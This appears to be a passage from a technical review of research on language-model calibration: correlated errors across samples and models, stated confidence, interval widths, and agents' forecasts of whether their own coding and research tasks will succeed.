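Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to examine how wrong majorities arise. They simulated a model with fixed preferences among the answers to each question, drawing each sample independently according to those preferences. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement behind wrong majorities on the science questions, 59% to 78% on the math questions, and nearly all of it in new tests of five open-weight models. As with the Fermi problems, the samples were close to independent draws centered on a wrong answer. More samples would give a more precise estimate of the model's preference but would not test whether the preferred answer is right.

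New evidence can reveal some of these errors. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, took eight samples per question from a small model on a medical exam. The samples were unanimous on 59% of the questions, and 13.4% of the unanimous answers were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Agreement can't separate the right unanimous answers from the wrong ones, because the vote is eight to zero in both cases. The researchers then retrieved documents that supported other answers and had the model answer again. The model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its correct ones. Most of the wrong answers stayed the same, but a change was evidence that the original answer was wrong.

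### Asking different models

Different models share less error than repeated samples of one model. In the Fermi experiment, the errors of single answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.591 across questions. The table shows what this implies if every model has the same error variance, again set to 1.

| Answers averaged | Variance among the answers | Squared standard error | True error variance of the average |
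|---|---|---|---|
| 30 from one model | 0.094 | 0.003 | 0.909 |
| 1 from each of 15 models | 0.409 | 0.027 | 0.618 |

The standard error is far too small in both rows. The variance among the answers understates the average's error variance by about a third when the answers come from different models, compared with almost tenfold when they come from the same model.

Mixing models improved the estimates only modestly. When Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models of similar accuracy, the error was 6.6% lower than the average error of teams that each used copies of just one of the five. But none of 4,928 mixtures did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

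Models also share errors on other kinds of questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and four options per question, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. On another with 349 models and usually ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Models from different companies therefore can't be assumed to make independent errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public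 link between them.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions, a task much like scoring an action. They defined a model's error as the difference between its rating and a human's. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65. The true correlation may be lower, because error was measured only against human ratings, which can themselves be wrong.

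Stronger models show the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested six frontier models as judges of which of two responses was better. The errors of judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as among judges from Google's Gemini family, and the six judges together were equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. Some of that correlation probably reflects chance, since an unlikely event that happens adds to the error of every forecaster who thought it unlikely.

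A vote among many models can therefore be much less reliable than it looks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, whose average accuracy was 75%. If each model had a 75% chance of answering each question correctly and their errors were independent, a majority would be right about 98% of the time. The actual vote was right 84% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes didn't show which model was right.

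An average correlation can also understate how often all the models are wrong together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 frontier models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs of models predicted far fewer such failures.

### Why disagreement worked better for code

Cross-model disagreement was more useful in a study of computer programs. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, ran sampled programs on the same test inputs and grouped those with identical outputs. They sampled six programs per problem and looked at problems where at least three were wrong. When all six came from a single small model, at least five were wrong in the same way on 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. When three came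 from each model, this happened on only 6%.

The 6% also reflects problems that only one of the two models got wrong, so it doesn't show that the models usually fail in different ways. But either kind of disagreement is a reason for an agent not to trust the answer.

Wei and colleagues then calculated semantic entropy from the mixed programs and used it to decide which answers to accept. With the threshold set to let through 5% of the wrong answers, they accepted 40% of the correct ones using entropy from Qwen3-8B alone and 72% using entropy from the two models together.

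Part of the improvement may come from the choice of partner. The correlation between entropy and correctness was −0.67 for Qwen3-8B alone and −0.74 for Qwen3-8B paired with GLM4-9B, but it was also −0.74 for GLM4-9B alone. A different pair did better than either of its members. Pairing models from the same family helped less, and adding a smaller model from the same family to gpt-oss-120B brought no improvement.

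Agreement is stronger evidence when two wrong answers are unlikely to match. Suppose two models are both right on 60% of questions and both wrong on 20%, with only one right on the remaining 20%. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time when both are wrong, as on the leaderboard with four options, they agree on a wrong answer for 12% of questions. The answers they agree on are then correct 83% of the time (0.60/0.72). If their wrong answers match only 5% of the time, this rises to 98%.

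A four-option question has only three wrong answers, but a program can go wrong in countless ways, so two faulty programs rarely behave identically unless they contain the same mistake. Tan and colleagues found a similarly low overlap for short factual answers. They took the questions on which one model made a self-consistent error, and a larger model from another family consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. The overlap may be low simply because the larger model knew more of the answers.

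Numerical estimates can share a large error without matching exactly. An agent can't run a value estimate on test inputs either, so errors in its value estimates are likely to resemble those on the Fermi problems and résumés more than faults in code.

An agent can look for models that share fewer errors, but those models may be less accurate. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the average error correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight judge was only 0.07, but the open-weight judges were less accurate. Adding them to the panel provided more independent evidence but didn't always make the majority vote more accurate.

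## How accurate is the confidence a language model states?

An agent can also ask a language model how sure it is, which takes one more line in the prompt instead of many samples or several models. Researchers have tested this mostly on questions whose answers they can check, such as exam questions. On these, the confidence recent models state often helps separate right answers from wrong ones. However, stated confidence changes with the wording of the request and tends to be too high on hard questions, and even a well-calibrated probability is not an error variance.

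### Ways to ask

The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage after its answer. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), for example, asks for a whole number from 0 to 100 and explains that 25 means a random guess among four options. Some researchers instead ask for a phrase such as "somewhat high" and convert it to a number. Others ask for a probability for every possible answer, which also shows whether the model had a close second choice.

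In another method, called P(True), researchers show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true, and record the probability that the model assigns to the word "True". They can also use token confidence, which is the probability that the model assigns to the words of the answer itself. Both methods need access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide.

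In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was fairly well calibrated for large models on many tasks with a single question and answer, as *Not One Belief* (2026) recounts. The same year, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to express calibrated confidence in words. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 later showed that training the model to be an assistant, partly on human preferences, had made its answer probabilities less well calibrated.

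Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the same effect in six open-weight models. On multiple-choice exam questions, the assistant versions were about 5 percentage points more accurate than the versions without assistant training, but they were less well calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.22 compared with 0.06.

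Tian and colleagues (2023) proposed using the probabilities that assistant models state, which they found were better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned internally to their answers. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that stated confidence was too high, and that agreement among sampled answers to the same question was a better guide.

### How the wording changes the result

Comparisons of stated and token confidence have often disagreed about which is better, and Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found a likely reason. They kept each model's answer and stated confidence fixed and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its token confidence. Across five small models and four question collections, token confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.57 when the answer followed the bare question,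 and 0.76 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, so it looked better than token confidence in the first case and worse in the second. The shift also appeared in larger models with up to 72 billion parameters.

A model's stated confidence can change with the wording of the prompt. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that short remarks conveying approval or criticism before the question consistently raised stated confidence. The remarks also weakened its link to the models' internal probabilities, so the extra confidence had no basis in those probabilities. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that asking for confidence in verbal expressions had more effect than changing the numerical scale or individual words of the request. Models with up to 32 billion parameters were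 the least consistent.

A model's stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models identical answers, either as their own earlier replies or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely each was to be correct. The table shows how much more confident models were in answers presented as their own, in percentage points.

| Method | Average of six open-weight models | GPT-5.2 |
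|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 16 | 8 |
| Stated percentage | 18 | 11 |
| Phrase converted to a number | 27 | 22 |

The largest difference for a single model was 46 points. On three other sets of questions, the average difference for the open-weight models ranged from 8 to 20 points, depending on the method.

For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's reply. Most of these replies were therefore ones the model would not have chosen, and three in four were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. Still, the models' confidence was inconsistent. Only one option can be right, so confidence in the four should add up to 100%, but the total averaged 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when the options appeared as the model's own replies, and 135% to 243% when they came from the user.

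If the effect carries over to plans, an agent would give its own plan an unfair advantage over one that a person suggested. It could also change how the agent's own plans rank against each other, because the 11-point increase isn't uniform. Some wrong answers received almost no confidence when they came from the user and up to 60% when presented as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence, which adds no expense and needs no retraining.

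### Accuracy and calibration on Confidence Bench

Confidence Bench has 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Fifty ask about moving objects, 50 require precise calculation, 50 ask for a particular word in a well-known text, and 50 ask for practically unknowable facts, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models answered every question three times. One human volunteer also answered them, with internet access and one minute per question.

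Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the fifteen models scored worse than this, although all five got more than half of the questions right. This can happen because the Brier score penalizes a wrong answer much more when the stated confidence is high.

A more demanding baseline is a model with the same accuracy that always states that accuracy as its confidence. If its accuracy is a, its Brier score is a(1 − a). The table adds this score for six of the models and the volunteer.

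| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

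Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score, but Gemini answered more questions correctly, while Claude's confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. The volunteer's confidence was the most informative, improving the score by 0.103 over constant confidence, compared with 0.079 for Claude and 0.040 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored equally well if it had stated 69% confidence in every answer.

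Larger models generally had better scores than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test, had the worst score. Nearly all of its stated probabilities were close to 25% or above 80%. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models tended to state 25% even though they were right considerably more often than that.

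### Hard and easy questions

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compares stated confidence with a known probability, using a test called LifeEval. The model is given a person's sex and current age. It guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability for any guess, so the researchers could measure the error in each stated probability without waiting for outcomes.

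On average, eleven models released between 2024 and mid-2025 were overconfident on the hardest version of the task and underconfident on the easiest. For the 1-year range, the hardest, their average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, the easiest, their average confidence was 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%. Psychologists find the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

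The effect can appear even when calibration is perfect. The agent described earlier that predicted 50% for every task was calibrated overall, but overconfident by 30 points on tasks with a 20% chance of success and underconfident by 30 points on tasks with an 80% chance. Any forecaster who fails to tell hard tasks from easy ones will show this pattern, so it is a sign of error variance whether or not the forecasts are calibrated.

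In LifeEval, the size of the effect depended on the kind of model. Guesses by five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had an average true probability of 54.2%. Guesses by six ordinary chat models averaged 52.8%, and the best possible guesses would have averaged 56.8%. The two groups were almost equally good at the task, but they differed greatly in how well they judged their chances of being right.

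| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average true probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

A straight-line correction of the stated figures would account for about 88% of the variance in the true probabilities when the correlation is 0.94, but only 23% when it is 0.48. The confidence of Claude Haiku 3, the weakest case, barely changed as the questions became harder, so its overconfidence rose almost point for point with difficulty. Chat models also rounded more, giving a multiple of 5% in 91% of their replies, compared with 61% for reasoning models. Rounding by itself adds little error, since it moves a figure by at most 2.5 points.

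Difficulty is unusually easy to judge in LifeEval because the prompt states the range. On five other question sets, the models had to estimate difficulty themselves. Across all six sets, their average stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school admission test and when judging whether a given answer was false. Most were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did well.

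### Newer models

Results for models from the second half of 2026 are mixed. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined agents that answer questions from evidence. In a version of the test where the evidence was hard to find, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in 118 of its 123 answers. Its average confidence in those 118 was 98.4%, but only 81.4% of them were right. Only one of the other five answers was right, so confidence below 90% was a useful but rare warning of error. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 stated a wider range of confidence levels.

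A later version, Claude Fable 5.2, gave informative confidence on a very different task. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) required models to name the author of an anonymous text, even when unsure, without searching the web or choosing from a list. When Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of 25% or more, it named the right person 87% of the time. It identified 55% of the authors in a set of 15,000 unpublished peer reviews. The 87% shows that its confidence helped to identify good answers, but not that it was calibrated, because many answers above the 25% cutoff may have had a stated confidence near 90%.

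Desai and colleagues also gave models only each author's name and asked how well they knew that author. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the writer of 92% of stories by authors it said it knew well, and fewer than 2% of texts by authors it said it didn't know at all. In this test, the model could report the limits of its knowledge without seeing the text.

### A stated probability is not an error variance

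Suppose an agent says that a plan has a 70% chance of success. If success is all that matters, 70% is the agent's estimate of the plan's value, not of the error in that estimate. The variance of the outcome is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, if the plan's true chance is 70%. As with the earlier forecasts of 50%, the error variance among calibrated forecasts of 70% can be anywhere from 0 to 0.21, depending on how much the plans' true chances differ.

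On exam questions, the error variance σ² is always at its upper limit, because an answer is already either right or wrong. If the stated confidence q is calibrated, that limit is q(1 − q). Most plans also involve chance, so q(1 − q) would usually be too high for forecasts about them. Even if an agent's good calibration on exam questions carries over to plans, it therefore doesn't give the agent the σ² of those forecasts.

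An agent that only compares chances of success may not need σ², since a calibrated probability needs no further shrinking. But many values are amounts, and for those the agent needs to state a range to show how large its error might be. If an agent estimates that a new supplier will save a company $100,000 a year and says it is 80% confident that the supplier is a good choice, the percentage doesn't show whether the company might save $90,000 instead or lose a million dollars.

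### Asking for a range

A 90% interval should contain the true value 90% of the time. If errors are normally distributed, the interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the estimate. If an agent values an action at 10, with a 90% interval from 5 to 15, that interval implies a standard deviation of about 3 and an error variance of about 9, the same figures as for action A in the earlier choice between A and B.

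The interval has to describe the action's true value and not its outcome, or its width will reflect chance as well as error.

Models' intervals contain the true value less often than their stated confidence implies. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked eleven models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions about quantities in the news, such as the size of a silver shortage. The models could search older articles first. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked for 95% intervals on 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) asked for rough estimates of physical and everyday quantities, with intervals of up to 99.8%.

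The last column of the table shows how much an error variance calculated from these intervals would underestimate the true one if the errors were normal and centered on the estimate.

| Test | Stated level | Share containing the truth | Variance too small by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Andriushchenko, best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90% | 79.1% | 1.7 |
| Qin and Andriushchenko, worst model (DeepSeek v3.2) | 90% | 61.5% | 3.6 |
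| Epstein and colleagues, average | 99% | 65% | 7.6 |
| Hobor and colleagues, best result | 95% | 44% | 11 |
| Hobor and colleagues, worst result | 95% | 9% | 300 |

B was the better option in the earlier choice between A and B. An agent that understates both error variances by a factor of 3.6 still picks B, but it expects B to be worth 6.5 when B is worth 5.6 on average. If the factor exceeds about 4.4, the agent picks A. At a factor of 11, it expects A to be worth 8.3 when A is worth 3.1 on average.

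The variance inferred from a model's interval can also depend on the confidence level requested. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the truth 63% of the time when Epstein and colleagues asked for 90% intervals, and 64% when they asked for 99%. For normal errors, a 99% interval should be 57% wider than a 90% one. If a model gives the same interval for both requests, the variance calculated from the 99% request is about 40% of that calculated from the 90% request. Newer models widen their intervals at higher levels, but too little. Stating the level still helps; in Qin and Andriushchenko's test, naming the 90% target raised the share of GPT-5.4's intervals that contained the truth from 68% to 75%.

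### Correcting the width

An agent can use questions with known answers to widen its intervals. Hobor and colleagues used 30% of their answers for this. For each one, they divided the model's error by the width of its interval. They used the ratio that about 95% of these cases did not exceed to rescale the remaining intervals. This method, a form of conformal prediction, brought coverage close to 95% for most combinations of model and subject.

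The right correction for one kind of question can be wrong for another. Two of the tests included Claude Opus 4.5. On news questions with background information, its 90% intervals contained the true value 65% to 73% of the time, depending on how much it reasoned, which implies a variance two to three times too small. On the statistics used by Hobor and colleagues, its 95% intervals contained the true value 43% of the time, which implies a variance about 12 times too small.

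Part of that difference may come from prompt wording. At least some of Hobor and colleagues' prompts asked for a "95% confidence interval" around a population percentage. In a published survey, such an interval usually accounts only for the error from sampling a limited number of people. A model that imitated such surveys would give a narrow interval even if it was unsure of the percentage.

In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) avoided this ambiguity by telling models to express their uncertainty about the population figure itself. The models stated a full probability distribution for each of 178 statistics, including a standard deviation, which is the closest equivalent to stating σ² directly. With normal errors, 80% of true values should lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the estimate. For statistics about company finance, the best models needed three standard deviations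 to cover 80%, so their stated variances were about 5.5 times too small. For statistics about jobs, the stated standard deviations tended to be too large, so an agent that applied a correction learned from finance questions would make its uncertainty estimates for jobs worse.

Rescaling also can't help if wider intervals don't go with larger errors. Renda and colleagues found that a larger stated standard deviation reliably indicated a larger error for health statistics, but not for finance or jobs. Qin and Andriushchenko found that wider intervals went with larger errors for all eleven models, though much more strongly for some than for others. They divided both the width and the error by the true answer, so an unexpectedly small true answer would increase both, which could account for part of the trend.

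In their results, an agent's interval contained the truth about 86% of the time when it answered after one round of searching, but 65% of the time after five rounds, probably because the agents searched longer on harder questions. The intervals also contained the truth less often when the quantity was very large. An agent can count its searches and see the size of its estimate, so it could learn from past cases how much to widen its intervals as either grows.

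## Can an agent predict whether its own work will succeed?

A coding agent that fixes a bug may read dozens of files, run commands and change its approach several times before it submits anything. To estimate its chance of success, it has to forecast work that it hasn't finished and that might go differently on another attempt, whereas a model rating its confidence in an exam answer is judging an answer that already exists. If success is all that matters, the agent's forecast is also its estimate of the value of taking on the task.

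The agent has to forecast whether the whole task will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), which covers agents trained to make such forecasts, rejects training them to predict whether the current step is correct. A long task usually has many valid routes, so several actions may be right at the same point.

### Forecasts before the work begins

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on Llama, GPT and Claude models. In the first, a model read each of 1,140 short Python tasks and stated the probability that it would solve the task in one attempt. The researchers then had it attempt every task separately. They warned the model in the prompt that failing a task it had expected to solve would be a very serious mistake.

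Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, though most could tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling them apart. Among the Claude models, however, the more capable ones were less overconfident and tended to have a higher AUROC.

Barkan and colleagues turned off extended reasoning for this experiment because a model could otherwise have solved the task in its hidden reasoning before making the forecast. The results therefore show how well a model predicts its own success on a task without first working through it.

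### When failure costs money

In the second experiment, a model could lose money by being overconfident. It was offered nine work contracts in a row, each for one Python task. For each contract, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct program earned $1 and a faulty one cost $1. The model then learned the result, and it could still see all the earlier contracts.

The researchers drew the tasks from 271 that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. They used each of the 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks once, so a model could solve exactly half of the contracts overall. A model would earn nothing on average if it accepted every contract or declined every contract. If it accepted only the ones it could solve, it would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

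Although the models were instructed to treat earlier failures as a sign of overconfidence, every model's average forecast was still above 50% at the ninth contract. Some models nevertheless began to make money. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose, although its AUROC did not improve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero.

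A model can profit in this way without getting any better at ranking contracts. Suppose that 50 of 100 contracts are solvable. A model gives 50 of the contracts a 90% chance of success, and 32 of those are solvable. It gives the other 50 an 80% chance, and 18 of those are solvable. Its AUROC is 0.64. If it accepts every contract with a forecast above 75%, it takes all 100 and breaks even. If a few failures then lead it to lower every forecast by 10 points, it accepts only the first group, gains $32 and loses $18, for a profit of $14. Its ranking hasn't changed, and its average forecast of 75% is still far above the 50% of contracts that are solvable.

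The model lowered its forecasts, which removed part of a constant bias that had distorted its comparison between accepting and declining a contract. Perfect foresight would have earned $50 on the same contracts, so most of the possible profit still depends on better telling apart the contracts the model will complete from those it will fail.

Poor results could come from bad forecasts or from bad use of good ones. To find out which, Barkan and colleagues grouped each model's decisions by how much money it had at the time. For each amount, they looked for a forecast cutoff above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. These cutoffs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. The models were therefore close to rational given their forecasts, but the forecasts were too high.

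The cutoffs also reveal the models' attitude to risk. At a cutoff of p, a rational agent with wealth w is indifferent between accepting and declining. If u is the value it places on its wealth, this means

p × [u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − p) × [u(w) − u(w − 1)]

The next dollar is then worth (1 − p)/p times as much as the last one. With a cutoff of 60%, for example, it is worth two thirds as much, so the agent is risk-averse. All the models were risk-averse, which helps explain why a small drop in their forecasts could lead them to decline many more contracts.

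Barkan and colleagues also checked that u rises with wealth, as it should for a rational agent, but the models could not have failed this check because the formula gives a rising u for any cutoff between 0 and 1. The evidence for rational choice is that each model applied its cutoffs consistently. Writing each decision directly after the forecast may have encouraged this consistency. The instructions told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about, which could account for some of their caution.

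### Forecasts during the work

An agent could improve its forecast as it learns more about a task. Barkan and colleagues tested this with ten models on 499 of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, per problem. It gave a new forecast after every call and a last one after submitting its work.

Only four of the ten models distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better after submission than after the first tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on the problems they would solve, which raised their AUROC at first. It also rose slowly on the problems they would fail, and their AUROC later fell below its starting level. Models that used extended reasoning did no better than the others.

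Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found the opposite drift on harder problems. They tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes 107 lines of code in four files. When the work was 25%, 50% and 75% complete, a separate copy of the same model looked at the agent's progress and estimated its chance of success. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, while its actual success rate was 27%.

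Claude's calibration error fell from 0.31 to 0.21 as it worked, but this doesn't show that it was learning from the work, because its AUROC also fell, from 0.62 to 0.52. Confidence dropped on 97% of Claude's tasks and 71% of GPT's, and average confidence on successful tasks stayed within 5 points of the average on failed ones. Claude's confidence fell more on the tasks it solved (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points). Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

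The drifts may differ because the two tests used different procedures. In Barkan and colleagues' test, the agent judged its own progress as it worked. In Kaddour and colleagues' test, a fresh copy of the agent read the unfinished work with instructions to consider signs of confusion. Unfinished work is likely to contain such signs whether or not it will succeed.

On research tasks, an agent's confidence can become informative at the end. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models search the web for answers to difficult questions and state their confidence at every step. The average AUROC was no more than 0.60 halfway through, still below 0.70 when 90% of the steps were done, and 0.85 at the last step.

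Li and colleagues attribute this to the agent changing direction during a run. On one set of questions, 87% of runs switched to a new line of search at least once, and the average was 8.5 switches per run. Confidence in a line of search that the agent later abandons is a weak predictor of whether the final answer is right. The correlation between confidence and success was below 0.15 before the last switch and rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 within five steps after it.

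Programming leaves less room for this, because earlier changes to files constrain what the agent can do next. When Li and colleagues tested three of the models on command-line tasks, the models switched less often, and the AUROC halfway through was 0.66 to 0.78.

The final forecasts on the research tasks were still much too high. The agents stated 65% confidence on average and had a calibration error of 0.34. Low confidence was a reliable sign of failure, since 95% of the runs that ended with confidence below 80% failed. But more than half of the failures ended with confidence of 80% or more.

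### Reviews of finished work

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for forecasts before and after the work. Beforehand, a copy of the model could read the task and the existing code but couldn't run anything. Afterwards, another copy reviewed the finished change, again without running tests. In a second version of the review, the researchers prompted the copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

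| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

A forecaster who said 50% for every task would have a Brier score of 0.25. All nine sets of forecasts in the table scored worse, from 0.26 to 0.77.

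All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the work than in the ordinary review afterwards, even though the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. For one task, the forecast before the work was a 45% chance of success, because the agent would have to know an exact setting name without being able to look it up. After seeing a tidy solution, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the solution failed.

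However, 100 tasks are too few to establish this. The 95% interval for GPT's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, the intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. The differences in AUROC could be due to chance, although the overconfidence is far too large to be.

The reviewers' lack of access to tests may also matter. Li and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.87 at the end of the command-line tasks, where agents could run their programs and see the results. The tasks and models were different, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from running code.

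### Looking for bugs

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs made every model's forecasts better calibrated. In one case, a one-line change that added a field to a library catalog failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25%, after finding that another part of the program would still leave the field out of its results.

When most tasks fail, lowering every forecast by the same amount improves calibration without using any information about individual tasks. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how much the forecasts fell on successful and failed tasks.

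| | Fall on successful tasks | Fall on failed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

For GPT, almost all of the effect was a uniform shift. Ordinary statistical recalibration of its first reviews gave a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. For Claude, the fall on successful tasks was about half as large as the fall on failed ones, and for Gemini it was a little over a quarter as large. The larger fall on failed tasks suggests that the search found real faults, though the difference between failed and successful tasks was not statistically significant for either model. The bug search also cost more, at $0.52 per task compared with $0.23.

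Asking several models did not solve the problem. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same result on 87% of the tasks, counting a forecast above 50% as a prediction of success. Only 13% of these unanimous predictions were correct. Nearly all of the unanimous predictions must have been predictions of success, since Gemini's forecasts averaged 99%. The models were all too optimistic, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right.

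With the bug-finding prompt, the models agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those predictions were correct. Kaddour and colleagues take this as a sign that the prompt revealed real uncertainty. But lower forecasts alone could produce much of the same change. When forecasts are closer to 50%, small differences put the models on opposite sides of 50%, and when most tasks fail, predicting failure more often increases accuracy.

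### Why confidence in each step is not enough

An agent might try to predict whether a long task will succeed by estimating each step's probability of success and multiplying the estimates. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses a coin toss to show why this can fail even if the agent judges every step perfectly.

Suppose a task has two steps, both of which must succeed, and one toss of a fair coin decides the outcome of both. Each step succeeds half the time, so an agent's 50% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two confidences gives 25% for the task. But the task succeeds 50% of the time if both steps succeed on heads, and never if the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, even though the agent's confidence in each step is the same in both cases.

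For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the missing information is the correlation ρ between their outcomes:

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The range of possible success rates for a task grows with the number of steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps and each succeeds 95% of the time. If the steps are independent, the task succeeds 36% of the time. If all the failures occur in the same runs, it succeeds 95% of the time, and if no two failures ever occur in the same run, it never succeeds.

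Multiplying the probabilities works if each one is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. An agent that judges steps separately doesn't have those probabilities. The example also assumes that one failed step ruins the task, whereas real agents often notice a mistake and try again. Counting a step as successful whenever the agent can still complete the task afterward would avoid that assumption, but judging this is as hard as forecasting the whole task.

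Lin and colleagues measured the dependence between an agent's steps in ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent does chores through text commands. They counted a step as wrong if it increased the agent's distance from its goal, which a planning program calculated. For one model, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of making no wrong step. The actual chance was 62%, because wrong steps tended to occur in the same runs.

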